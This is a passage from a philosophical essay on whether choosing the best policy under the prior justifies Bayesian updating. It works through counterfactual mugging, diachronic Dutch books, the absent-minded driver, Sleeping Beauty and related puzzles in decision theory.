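where EU(a | E) is the expected utility of a by the posterior. Changing the act for one observation changes only one term of this sum, and P(E) multiplies the value of every act in that term equally. So the policy with the highest value by the prior has, for each observation, the act with the highest value by the posterior. If P(E) is zero, the policy may assign E any act at all, and conditionalization gives no answer either, since it would require dividing by zero.

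P. M. Brown used the same algebra in 1976 to defend updating. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out his reasoning, which runs in the opposite direction. He starts with the best posterior act for each observation, multiplies its value by the probability of the observation, and adds up the results. An agent who plans to conditionalize therefore expects to do at least as well as she would by any other updating rule, and sometimes better. A believer in updating can take this to show that good policies follow from good beliefs. Someone who accepts the first strength of the priority claim, on which updating is justified only where it agrees with the best policy, will instead take it to show that updating is justified here because it agrees with the best policy.

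One application favours the second reading because it doesn't need beliefs. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* considers how natural selection would act on an organism's policy for responding to environmental signals. The policy with the highest expected reproductive output selects, for each signal, the act with the highest expected output given that signal. An organism with this policy behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and updated them by conditionalization, whether or not anything in it resembles a belief. Here the policy's advantage explains why the organism acts like a Bayesian, but leaves open what a creature that does have beliefs ought to believe.

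### When the sum comes apart

The derivation's main condition is that neither the probability of a world nor the payoff in it depends on the policy's response to observations the agent doesn't make there. The urn satisfies this condition because the forecast for "red, then white" can't change which ball comes out after "white, then red".

Counterfactual mugging breaks it. The two terms in the value of a policy are:

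- *Heads:* 0.5 × 10,000 if the policy says to pay on tails, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Tails:* 0.5 × (−100) if the policy says to pay on tails, and 0 if it doesn't.

The first term concerns a world where the agent sees heads, but its value depends on the entry for tails. Someone who updates on tails drops the first term and keeps the second, so she counts a cost of 50 and ignores a benefit of 5,000. If Omega gave everyone the prize on heads, the first term would be the same for every policy, and she would refuse under both methods. Parfit's hitchhiker also violates the condition, because the probability that he stays in the desert depends on what he would do in town.

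Three further conditions are easier to overlook. The agent must value a policy by adding up its results, weighted by a single set of probabilities. She must be free to combine any act for one observation with any act for another. She must also not return to the same state of information without knowing it, as someone with a poor memory might.

Having several moves in a row does not by itself stop the choice of a policy from reproducing Bayesian updating. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* points out that a player who forgets nothing, and whose utility is the sum of what she earns at each move, can treat every state of information as a separate problem, as the forecaster does with the urn.

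When the conditions hold, free information can't make an agent worse off, because ignoring it is one of her policies. In the umbrella example, the commuter's best policy without a forecast is always to carry the umbrella, which is worth −2, and the best policy with a forecast is worth −1.4. In the mugging, information can leave a follower of TDT worse off. She would pay almost $4,950 to give Omega her answer *before* she hears how the coin landed, because she knows that she will refuse if she hears "tails" first. A follower of UDT has no such reason to avoid the news.

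### Two meanings of dynamic consistency

Dynamic consistency, economists' main justification for updating, requires an agent to carry out the plans she made in advance. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, note that under expected utility, an agent who updates by Bayes' rule will carry out her plans, and that no other way of updating guarantees this.

In the urn example, suppose that after seeing one red ball, the agent would set her probability that the second ball is red at 1/2 instead of 4/9. She learns in advance that if the first ball is red, someone will offer her a ticket for 47 cents that pays $1 if the second is also red. Before the first draw, she values the ticket at about 44 cents if the first ball is red, so she plans to refuse it. After seeing the red ball, she values it at 50 cents and buys it. For any new probability other than 4/9,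 some price would produce a similar conflict between her plan and her later choice.

Their formal condition is narrower than the idea of sticking to a plan. In their example, someone divides a fixed budget among bets on different events. Once she learns which event occurred, she wishes she had put all her money on that one, but it would be absurd to call her inconsistent. They therefore compare the chosen plan only with alternatives that have *the same consequences if the event does not occur*.

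Because of this restriction, the condition doesn't compare paying with refusing after tails in counterfactual mugging, since the two have different consequences on heads. An agent who refuses to pay therefore satisfies it. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent in this case because agents who follow them refuse Omega, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if he had asked beforehand. That is true if dynamic inconsistency means failing to carry out the best plan, but the economists' theorem uses a narrower sense. A defender of the priority claim who extends the economists' justification of updating to the mugging has to argue separately that an agent should still follow the best plan when all its benefits lie in a world that didn't occur.

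Economists usually pair dynamic consistency with a second condition called *consequentialism*, which has little to do with the moral theory of that name. Galanis defines it as the requirement that an agent's preferences after learning something not depend on her past actions, on payoffs she has missed, or on events that didn't happen. Ghirardato includes both conditions in his study of how expected utility and Bayesian updating fit together. Someone who pays Omega after tails violates consequentialism, because her preference for paying depends on the prize for heads, while refusing satisfies it but departs from the best plan. The commuter in the umbrella example can satisfy consequentialism and still carry out the best plan.

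One could try to rescue consequentialism by counting more things as consequences. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* considers a player who cares whether his opponent Barbara would have started shouting at him at a point the game never reached. He seems to violate consequentialism, but he satisfies it if Barbara's counterfactual behaviour counts as part of the outcome. Similarly, the outcome of paying Omega could include the fact that the agent would have won on heads. Paying then looks reasonable after tails, but only if she values that fact at more than $100 even though she never receives the money. This changes what she wants, and enough such changes could make almost any choice satisfy consequentialism.

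### A conflict without a predictor

Consequentialism can conflict with the best plan even when nobody predicts anything. Hanany and Klibanoff describe an urn of 120 balls, based on an example by Daniel Ellsberg. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on black or red and wins $1 if she is right. If it is yellow, she gets nothing in the first version of the game and $1 in the second.

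This agent doesn't assign a single probability to red. She considers every value from 1/4 to 5/12, and judges each plan by its lowest expected payoff:

| | Plan to bet on black | Plan to bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| First game: yellow pays nothing | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second game: yellow pays $1 | 7/12 | 2/3 |

She plans to bet on black in the first game and on red in the second. But once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, the two games are identical. If she applies Bayes' rule to every probability on her list, the lowest value is 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so she bets on black in both games and abandons her plan in the second.

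Hanany and Klibanoff propose rules that keep her to the plan by selecting which of the probabilities she updates. In the second game, she could keep only those that give black a probability between 4/9 and 1/2 after the news. Red is then worth at least 1/2, and she bets on it. Her updated probabilities now depend on what she planned and which options she had. This is very close to the first strength of the priority claim, because the plan comes first and the rule then selects new probabilities that make her carry it out.

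It works as a way of organizing choices but is much harder to accept as an account of belief, because the amount a yellow ball would have paid has no bearing on whether a ball that isn't yellow is black.

### What Hammond's trees leave out

The economist Peter Hammond derived expected utility and Bayes' rule from conditions on *decision trees*. According to a summary of his 1988 article *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, these diagrams branch when the agent makes a choice, when a random event with known odds occurs, or when she learns something about the world that had been uncertain.

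Hammond requires behaviour to be consistent in subtrees, so that an agent does the same thing at a later point whether she treats the rest of the tree as part of a larger problem or as a separate problem. He also requires that when two trees offer the same consequences, the agent's behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both. This is consequentialism in the sense that McClennen quotes in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

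He derives the *independence axiom* from these conditions. Under this axiom, an agent who prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to the same lottery with B in place of A. He then obtains expected utility by adding a continuity condition, and subjective probabilities and Bayes' rule by adding further assumptions.

The umbrella example shows how the conditions lead to updating. In one tree the commuter chooses a policy at night, and in another she decides after hearing the forecast. Both trees offer the same combinations of wet and dry mornings, so she must end up with the same combination in both. Her choice after the forecast must therefore match the best policy.

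Counterfactual mugging doesn't fit into either kind of tree. If we draw the agent's choice first and let Omega respond to it, she chooses between getting nothing for certain and a lottery over $10,000 and −$100, and she pays. If we draw the coin first, with a choice only after tails, the heads branch has to end in a fixed payoff or a fixed chance of the prize. She then gains nothing by paying, so she refuses. The two trees have different consequences, so Hammond's conditions allow her to pay in the first and refuse in the second.

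His theorem therefore doesn't settle what she should do in Nesov's case. His diagrams assume that what happens on one branch doesn't depend on what the agent *would* do on another, and that assumption fails here. Omega would need a fourth kind of branch point, like AlephNeil's telepathic robots, whose behaviour depends on the player's strategy. Insisting that every real problem fits an ordinary tree amounts to assuming that the prediction stays fixed while the agent decides, which a follower of UDT or FDT rejects.

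### Betting against someone who doesn't conditionalize

A defender of updating can look for support that doesn't depend on keeping to plans. Many philosophers have turned to the *diachronic Dutch book*, a set of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss. David Lewis devised the Dutch book argument for updating, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Take the agent who would move to 1/2 after one red ball, although her prior probability for a second red ball given a first is 4/9. A bookmaker who knows this can proceed as follows:

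1. Before the first draw, he buys a ticket from her for $8. She must pay him $18 if the second ball is red, but they cancel the deal if the first is white. By her prior this price is fair, since 4/9 of $18 is $8.
2. He also bets her 50 cents at even odds that the first ball is white.
3. If the first ball is red, he sells her an identical ticket for $9, which now seems fair to her because she gives a second red ball a probability of 1/2.

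| | First ball red | First ball white |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket she sells | +$8.00 | $0 |
| Ticket she buys | −$9.00 | $0 |
| Bet on the first ball | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

The two tickets cancel out regardless of the second ball's colour, so she loses 50 cents in every case. If she would instead move to a number below 4/9, the bookmaker can reverse the transactions.

Critics deny that such a loss reveals a fault in her beliefs. *U-Phil* (2012), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, quotes Colin Howson's view that Bayesian theory contains no rules for updating. Howson objected that the argument would make anyone incoherent who realizes that she may later be induced to act irrationally. A driver might know that after three drinks she will be far too confident of getting home safely. A bookmaker could make money from this, but her sober prediction is correct.

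The argument judges a *plan for betting* from a standpoint before the first draw, and this matters more for the priority claim. It supports conditionalization because the alternative is a bad policy. The same reasoning counts against refusing Omega, provided that the agent can bet on his coin before the toss. If she will pay on tails, she can bet $5,050 on tails at even odds, which leaves her with $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950 on heads and −$100 + $5,050 = $4,950 on tails. A refuser who makes no bets gets nothing either way. Whatever bets a refuser makes on the coin, she could have had $4,950 more on both heads and tails by being disposed to pay and betting another $5,050 on tails.

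Yet the payer and the refuser have the same beliefs. Each gives tails a probability of 1/2 before the toss and 1 after seeing it. The refuser forgoes a sure gain even though she conditionalizes perfectly, so if she is making a mistake, it must be in how she acts on her beliefs.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, accepts that these arguments belong together and rejects all of them. He relies on Brian Hedden's idea of *time-slice rationality*, on which a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. If that is right, a loss that results from choices made at different times doesn't show that any one of those choices was irrational, and an agent doesn't have to carry out a plan just because she once judged it best. DiGiovanni can consistently refuse to pay Omega, but he has to give up dynamic consistency and diachronic Dutch books as reasons for conditionalizing.

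He can keep the probability of 4/9. An agent who has seen one red ball drawn knows that nine balls remain and that four of them are red. That is a good reason to give red a probability of 4/9, and it doesn't depend on her earlier plans or on any bets. She does have to treat the remaining balls as equally likely to be drawn next, which requires something like a prior, but she could do that without ever having selected a policy.

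### Updating for the sake of accuracy

*Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) is the main attempt to justify conditionalization as a rule for belief alone. Greaves and Wallace replace ordinary utility with *epistemic utility*, which depends on an agent's credences and the actual state of the world. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. Dai's logarithmic score can serve as a measure of epistemic utility if we treat the forecasts as credences. The urn is then an example of their result, and the agent needs to want only accurate beliefs.

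This gives a defender of updating an aim that is independent of money and predictors. But the argument still uses the prior to select a rule. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* describes the standard defence as the claim that, *before the evidence is in*, an agent should expect to do better by conditionalizing. Its own argument assesses the prior and the updating rule as a pair. If the two don't fit together by conditionalization, some other pair is more accurate whatever the world is like. This argument doesn't rely on the agent's own expectations, but it still evaluates a plan for responding to evidence.

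Accuracy arguments evaluate plans, so they need the same separation between worlds as Dai's urn. Suppose a coin lands tails, the agent sees it, and Omega asks her to be only 90% confident that it landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have taught her the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions on which she is otherwise at 50%, but only if she would have complied on tails. Her inaccuracy on each question is the squared difference between 1 and her credence in the true answer. Complying raises her inaccuracy by 0.1² = 0.01 on tails and lowers it by 100 × 0.5² = 25 on heads. Under her prior, a policy of complying lowers her expected inaccuracy by about 12.5.

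Most people would say that Omega has offered her a bribe to doubt what she has plainly seen, and that her evidence still supports certainty. This seems better than saying that she should doubt it, which extends the first strength of the priority claim to belief itself. But anyone who agrees with them can't hold that conditionalization is right *because* it has the highest expected accuracy, since in this case it doesn't. They need to say that a belief should fit the evidence the agent now has, even when a different policy would make her beliefs more accurate on average.

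### Believing in tails and paying anyway

After seeing tails, a follower of UDT can believe that the coin landed tails and still act on the policy that was best under her prior. Suppose that just before she answers Omega, a stranger offers to sell her a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The stranger makes no predictions, and her answer to him doesn't affect what happens if the coin lands heads. Buying the ticket on seeing tails adds half a cent (0.5 × 1 cent) to the expected value of her policy, so she buys it. She would refuse a ticket on heads at any price, yet she still gives Omega the $100.

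She bets with the stranger as if she were certain of tails, because the bet is separable from everything else. The posterior gives her the right answer for every decision of this sort without her having to consider worlds that make no difference to it, but she needs the prior for her dealings with Omega.

This combination creates a difficulty for anyone who defines credences by betting behaviour. If an agent's probability for tails is whatever her choices reveal, the stranger would conclude that it is 1, while an observer who saw only her payment to Omega might conclude that she still gives heads a substantial chance. To recover a single number, one has to count only separable bets. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, starts from an agent's preferences among plans that specify which actions and bets to choose on receiving each piece of information. From these preferences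 he derives a unique prior and a set of posteriors, which may differ with the agent's actions but follow from the prior by Bayes' rule. This result shows how to *identify* beliefs from preferences, and someone who thinks that beliefs explain the preferences can accept it too.

The first strength of the priority claim is therefore much more secure for action than for belief. If the prior is the right standpoint for choosing, an agent should act on her posterior only when doing so carries out the best policy, and the algebra shows when it does. A refuser who rejects this standpoint makes no mathematical mistake. For belief, the claim doesn't follow even if the standpoint is right. A spectator with no bets to place or forecasts to announce should still give red a probability of 4/9 after seeing one red ball drawn.

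## The absent-minded driver and the coloured rooms: acting without an agreed probability

Choosing a policy no longer matches Bayesian updating when an agent can return to the same state of information without knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give the example of a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (4), and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel (1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

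The driver's case tests the second strength of the priority claim, that the right action can be determined even when self-locating probabilities are disputed. He can easily calculate the best plan while still at the bar, but it is much harder to say how confident he should be, on reaching an exit, that it is the first one.

### The plan made in the bar

Suppose the driver can't randomize. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1, so he plans to continue. He will then reach both exits, and on reaching one he may think it equally likely to be either. Exiting now looks worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice what he gets by continuing to the motel. Yet he wants the same things as before, and he has learned nothing since the bar, where he already knew that he would reach an exit. If he concludes that he is someone who exits, then he must be at the first exit, because such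 a person never reaches the second, and exiting there gets him 0, the worst outcome.

He does better by randomizing. Let p be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomizing can beat every fixed policy only for an agent who may pass through the same state of information twice on one journey. They credit the result to a 1957 paper by John Isbell, who thought of the decision maker as an organization in which head office chooses one policy and the agents all act on it at different times.

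The trouble returns when the driver reaches an exit. Under his plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three. Of all the exits he reaches, 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5, are therefore first exits. Suppose he gives this probability to being at the first, and assumes that any new p he picks will govern both this exit and a later one. A given p then looks worth

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

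This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. So he wants to continue only a third of the time. A driver who did this at both exits would average 1, which is less than the 4/3 he expected in the bar.

He can't settle at 1/3 either. Someone who continues a third of the time is at the first exit with probability 3/4, and redoing the calculation with 3/4 gives p = 1/2. Further revisions converge on 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this is the only policy the driver would not want to revise on the road, even though another policy has a higher expected payoff.

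### Changing one choice or both

According to Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, a whole volume of the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* went to this problem. The best-known reply in it is by Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, who hold that the driver reasons differently in the bar and on the road but that no inconsistency results. At an exit he can determine only what he does there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to follow the plan there, his options are worth:

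- *Leaving:* 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- *Continuing:* 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Continuing and leaving are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. If he expects to continue with probability p at the other exit, continuing now is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving. The numerator is the slope of the plan's value with respect to p, so he is indifferent exactly when p maximises that value.

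This test can approve bad policies as well as good ones. Suppose someone waits at each exit and offers the driver 1.5 to end his trip there. Always accepting is worth 1.5, which beats every other policy. But a driver who expects to refuse and follow his old plan values the rest of the trip at 1.6, so he refuses and gets only 4/3 on average.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their response to the critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why a rational driver should regard a change of mind as a single event, with no bearing on what he does when identical circumstances come up again. They make a related objection to Itzhak Gilboa's model of the driver as two separate agents. Two agents could arrange for one always to leave and the other always to continue, which would give them an average payoff of 2, more than the driver can get with any policy.

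The question about changes of mind is hard for anyone who thinks identical twins should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The driver at the other exit is an exact twin, so followers of TDT and UDT let both choices vary together. But that needn't lead them to 1/3, because Piccione and Rubinstein's driver makes a separate mistake when he changes p but keeps the 3/5 he calculated from the old p.

Dai discussed the problem in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. One commenter there lets the belief change with the choice, so that the probability of being at the first exit is always 1/(1 + p). The expected payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. This answer is still wrong because, as the commenter explains, a trip that passes both exits counts twice in the average but pays only once.

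The driver could instead count each trip once, giving each complete trip the probability it had in the bar and dividing that probability equally between the exits he reaches on it. Under the plan, the probability of being at the first exit is then 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed that, with this method, a policy is worth the same at an exit as it was in the bar. So a driver who varies both choices arrives at the original plan. But if he varies only the present choice, leaving is worth 1.33 and continuing is worth 1.67, so he departs from the plan.

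The table gives the value of p that each combination recommends:

| | Belief counts every exit reached | Belief counts every trip once |
|---|---|---|
| Only the present choice varies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Both choices vary, and the belief with them | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Two of the four combinations recover the best plan, but they assign different probabilities to the driver being at the first exit.

Dai's solution uses neither belief. He writes the highway as a world-program that calls the driver's decision procedure S once or twice, with a fresh random string each time. The payoff is 0 if the first call returns "exit", 4 if only the second does, and 1 otherwise. S averages the payoff over all strings and returns "exit" for a third of them. A participant in the discussion was uneasy that this works without assigning a probability to being at the first exit, because it then gives no guidance about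 what to believe.

Another participant saw this as an advantage, arguing that the driver can't use the probability of being at the first exit to decide, because it depends on how he decides. He has to choose p first and calculate the probability afterwards. This is the strongest support the driver's case gives to the priority claim, because there is a definite sense in which the policy comes before the belief. But Aumann and colleagues' driver looks for a belief and a policy that fit each other, and neither has to come first. Fixing the policy at 2/3 also doesn't settle whether the driver should believe 3/5 or 2/3.

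Someone who only watches and bets has the same difficulty. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and his colleagues consider a passenger in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each exit. He can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the trip the ticket is worth $25, so he shouldn't buy it. If he can buy one at every exit and can't tell the exits apart, buying each time gains him $5 on average:

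1/2 × (−30) + 1/4 × (−60) + 1/4 × (200 − 60) = 5.

He would have got the same result by assigning a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit, which makes the chance of winning 1/3. Counting every exit when assigning probabilities gives the right answer here because he is offered a separate bet at each one.

### Twenty copies in red and green rooms

Yudkowsky devised a case in which many people share a decision, and how many depends on a coin, which is really a binary digit of pi that nobody present has worked out. Twenty copies of an agent wake in separate rooms, and each sees only the colour of her own. The experimenter asks the copies in green rooms whether to accept a deal that pays $1 to everyone in a green room and takes $3 from everyone in a red room. The deal goes ahead only if they all say yes. Each copy cares equally about all twenty.

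| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Green rooms | 18 | 2 |
| Red rooms | 2 | 18 |
| Total if the deal goes ahead | 18 − 6 = 12 | 2 − 54 = −52 |

Before the experiment, a policy of saying yes has an expected value of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −$20, so the agent wants her copies to refuse. A copy who wakes in a green room may reason that heads has a probability of 90%, because 18 of the 20 rooms are green on heads and only 2 on tails. The deal then looks worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = +$5.60, so she says yes.

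The conflict remains even if the copies care only about the number of paperclips in the world, so it does not come from counting the gains of one's fellow copies twice, as Yudkowsky at first suspected. If the deal creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, its expected value is −1 before the experiment and 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 after updating. Yudkowsky concluded that agents who update on this kind of evidence would want to rewrite themselves to stop doing so. He was unhappy with this conclusion, because an agent that does not update in this way seems unable to deny that it is a Boltzmann brain, a momentary mind produced by a random fluctuation.

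The case is poor evidence against the 90%, because the same problem arises without copies. Suppose twenty ordinary people each draw a ball from an urn that holds 18 green balls and 2 red ones on heads, and the reverse on tails. Anyone who draws a green ball should be 90% confident of heads by ordinary conditionalization, with no puzzle about who or where she is. If those with green balls then vote on the same deal for a common fund, the figures are again −20 and +5.60. So the mistake must lie in how the voter uses her 90%.

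The way to find it is to ask what her vote changes. On heads it makes a difference only if the other 17 voters with green balls say yes, and on tails only if one other does. If she expects each of them to say yes with probability q, voting yes is worth

0.9 × 12 × q¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52 × q.

The $5.60 figure assumes that q is 1. Her vote is worth $3.96 at q = 0.99, and its value is negative when q is below about 0.955. A causal decision theorist with reasonable beliefs can therefore say yes because she expects the others to, or no because she doesn't. Both answers are stable, but only a policy of saying no avoids the loss of $20. A follower of UDT compares −$20 with $0 and says no, whatever probability she assigns to heads.

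Nick Bostrom suggested another way to reach that answer. A copy who says yes is one of 18 who bring about the result on heads and one of 2 on tails, so she should take responsibility for only that share of it. For the paperclips this gives 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, and the copies refuse. Dividing by the number of people in green rooms exactly cancels the effect of updating on being one of them. An agent could skip both steps, stay with 50%, and give the same answers, so an observer couldn't tell from them which method she used.

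### The price of a ticket on tails

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, concludes from puzzles like these that probability is the wrong tool for them. He returns to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on how she values what her other self receives:

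- *She adds up the gains.* Buying at a price x is worth 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x, so she buys below £2/3.
- *She averages the gains over her wakings.* Buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, so she buys below £1/2.

As with Matolcsi's bets, the calculations for both Beauties use only the coin's own chance. An onlooker would still take the first Beauty for a *thirder*, who gives heads 1/3 and tails 2/3, and the second for a *halfer*, who gives each 1/2.

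Armstrong extends the result from Sunday to the moment of waking by assuming that an agent can commit her later selves to a decision, provided they will remember the commitment and want the same things. Some versions of the puzzle don't begin with a Sunday, because the experimenter creates one or two people depending on the coin. For these, he also assumes that a problem's history is irrelevant if the agents, options and consequences are the same.

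Selfish copies are harder to handle, because the value of a policy to one of them seems to depend on how likely he is to be each copy. Armstrong replies that "selfish" has at least two meanings. Suppose tails creates both Beauty and Snow White, and heads creates one of them, chosen at random. If Beauty cares only about her own body, the heads world that contains only Snow White doesn't matter to her. The ticket is then worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2 to her, and she buys it at any price below £2/3. If she counts whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person has the same mind, the ticket is worth −x/2 + (1 − x)/2, and she buys it below £1/2.

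That removes the self-locating probability, but only for someone willing to adopt one of the two definitions. A copy who just wants money for herself, whoever she turns out to be, may feel that Armstrong has changed her desire without answering her question. He does think selfishness is an unstable notion here. He also concedes that a causal decision theorist could reject the principle he uses for selfish copies, because it treats their decisions as linked even though neither causes the other.

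Armstrong's approach helps with a long-standing problem for halfers. On a common version of their view, an observer reasons as if someone had picked her at random from a *reference class*, and her probabilities change with the size of that class, for no evident reason. Armstrong finds the same pattern in prices. If Beauty averages over her own wakings and n other people, her highest price is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 1/2 when n is 0, 4/7 when n is 1 and about 0.65 when n is 10, and it approaches 2/3 as n grows. Although such a drift is puzzling in beliefs, it is expected in averages, because adding bystanders dilutes every gain and loss.

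The theory also extends to agents who aren't identical. Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents might reach, and calls it self-confirming if it would be true whenever both agents believed it. For twins in a prisoner's dilemma, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not. A follower of anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. For example, suppose each waking Beauty has a separate 50% chance of valuing the ticket at 5 pence more because she likes its colour. The two can still count on deciding alike at any price below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it. Armstrong offers this as a practical proposal and doesn't claim that rationality requires it. He leaves open how agents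 with different aims should divide what they gain.

### Credence and decision rule as a pair

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3, using a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose she is a halfer who follows CDT and adds up her gains. On Sunday she accepts a fair bet that wins her 70p on tails and loses her 70p on heads. At each waking a bookmaker then offers her 60p for a ticket that pays £1 on tails. She values the ticket at 50p, so she sells. On heads she sells one ticket and ends with −70p + 60p, a loss of 10p. On tails she sells two, losing 40p on each, and ends with 70p − 80p, which is also a loss of 10p.

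But a halfer who follows EDT doesn't sell. If she sells now, that is excellent evidence that she also sells at her other waking, so she counts the loss on tails twice. Her highest price for the ticket is 2/3, the same as for a thirder who follows CDT:

| | Gives tails 1/2 | Gives tails 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Follows EDT | 2/3 | 4/5 |

In 2010, the philosopher R. A. Briggs argued that thirders should use CDT and halfers should use EDT. Bets therefore test a credence and a decision rule together. Someone already sure of one can use the bets to work out the other, but the bets can't establish both.

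Even this arrangement fails if the rooms are painted. On heads, the researchers wake Beauty once, in a red room or a blue one with equal chance. On tails they wake her twice, once in each colour. A halfer who sees red and simply discards the worlds her evidence excludes drops "heads and blue", and her credence in tails rises to 2/3. If she follows EDT and thinks she would choose alike in either colour, she still counts two tickets on tails, so she will pay up to 80p for each. If she buys at 75p, having made an even bet of 62.5p on heads on Sunday, she loses 12.5p however the coin lands. A thirder who follows EDT loses in the same way. The best policy is still to pay no more than 2/3 of a pound, since the paint doesn't change how often she buys or what she wins.

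Armstrong objects that the Dutch books treat the Monday bettor and the Tuesday bettor as one bettor with shared money, which assumes an answer to how much each cares about the other. A Beauty who averages over her awakenings will trade at 1/2, and by her own standard she hasn't lost anything. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends the halfer more directly, arguing that her exposure to a Dutch book doesn't show that she is irrational.

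### Beliefs made to fit the best policy

In every case so far, some pairing of belief and decision rule has recovered the best policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether a causal decision theorist can always recover it by changing what she believes about where she is (*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*).

In Newcomb's problem she can. If the predictor works by simulating her, she may be the simulation. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so she takes one box for purely causal reasons.

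Whenever everything that depends on her policy is an exact copy of her, the ex ante optimal policy is among those that CDT allows a thirder. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for cases like the driver's. Cooper and colleagues want to extend it to looser kinds of dependence, and they test their methods on two sisters, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to decide twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

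| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Theodora thinks much as Dorothea does, but less decisively. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora isn't simulating anyone, but she behaves just as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore pretend that she might be any one of six simulations or the real Dorothea, and assign each possibility a probability of 1/7. With these probabilities, the best policy, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time, passes the causal test.

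Two other policies also pass the test. One is always defecting, which is worth about 2.08, compared with 2.19 for the best policy. The other is cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy. The test checks only whether a small change in p would help, so it can't distinguish a maximum from a minimum. Revised beliefs therefore allow a causal decision theorist to choose well but don't require her to.

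Cooper and colleagues also cover every case in which the other parties' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. Roughly, she should weight each place she might be by how strongly events there depend on her. The ex ante optimal policy always passes the causal test under such beliefs, but the beliefs aren't unique. In another version of the sisters' problem, one acceptable set of beliefs gives Dorothea a probability of 1/3 of being herself and another gives her 1/6, and both support the same policy. Since these probabilities can vary this much without affecting any choice, they look more like tools for calculation than opinions about where Dorothea is.

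The method fails when a tiny change of policy can make a large difference. Cooper and colleagues report that, for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always lets a causal decision theorist adopt the best policy. A simple case makes this plausible. A predictor pays an agent $100 only if her probability of pressing the left of two buttons is exactly 1/2, and pressing left also earns a $1 bonus. The best policy is to press left half the time, which is worth $100.50 on average. A causal decision theorist will be content with this policy only if she is indifferent between the buttons. The possibility that she is really pressing gives her a reason to prefer left. To offset that reason, she must believe that if she is instead part of the prediction, pressing right makes the $100 more likely.

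If the bonus moves to the right button, the best policy stays the same, but she needs the opposite belief to be content with it. Cooper and colleagues require that beliefs about one's location not depend on the payoffs, which seems a minimal requirement. No belief that meets it works for both placements of the bonus, unless she is certain that she isn't the one really pressing.

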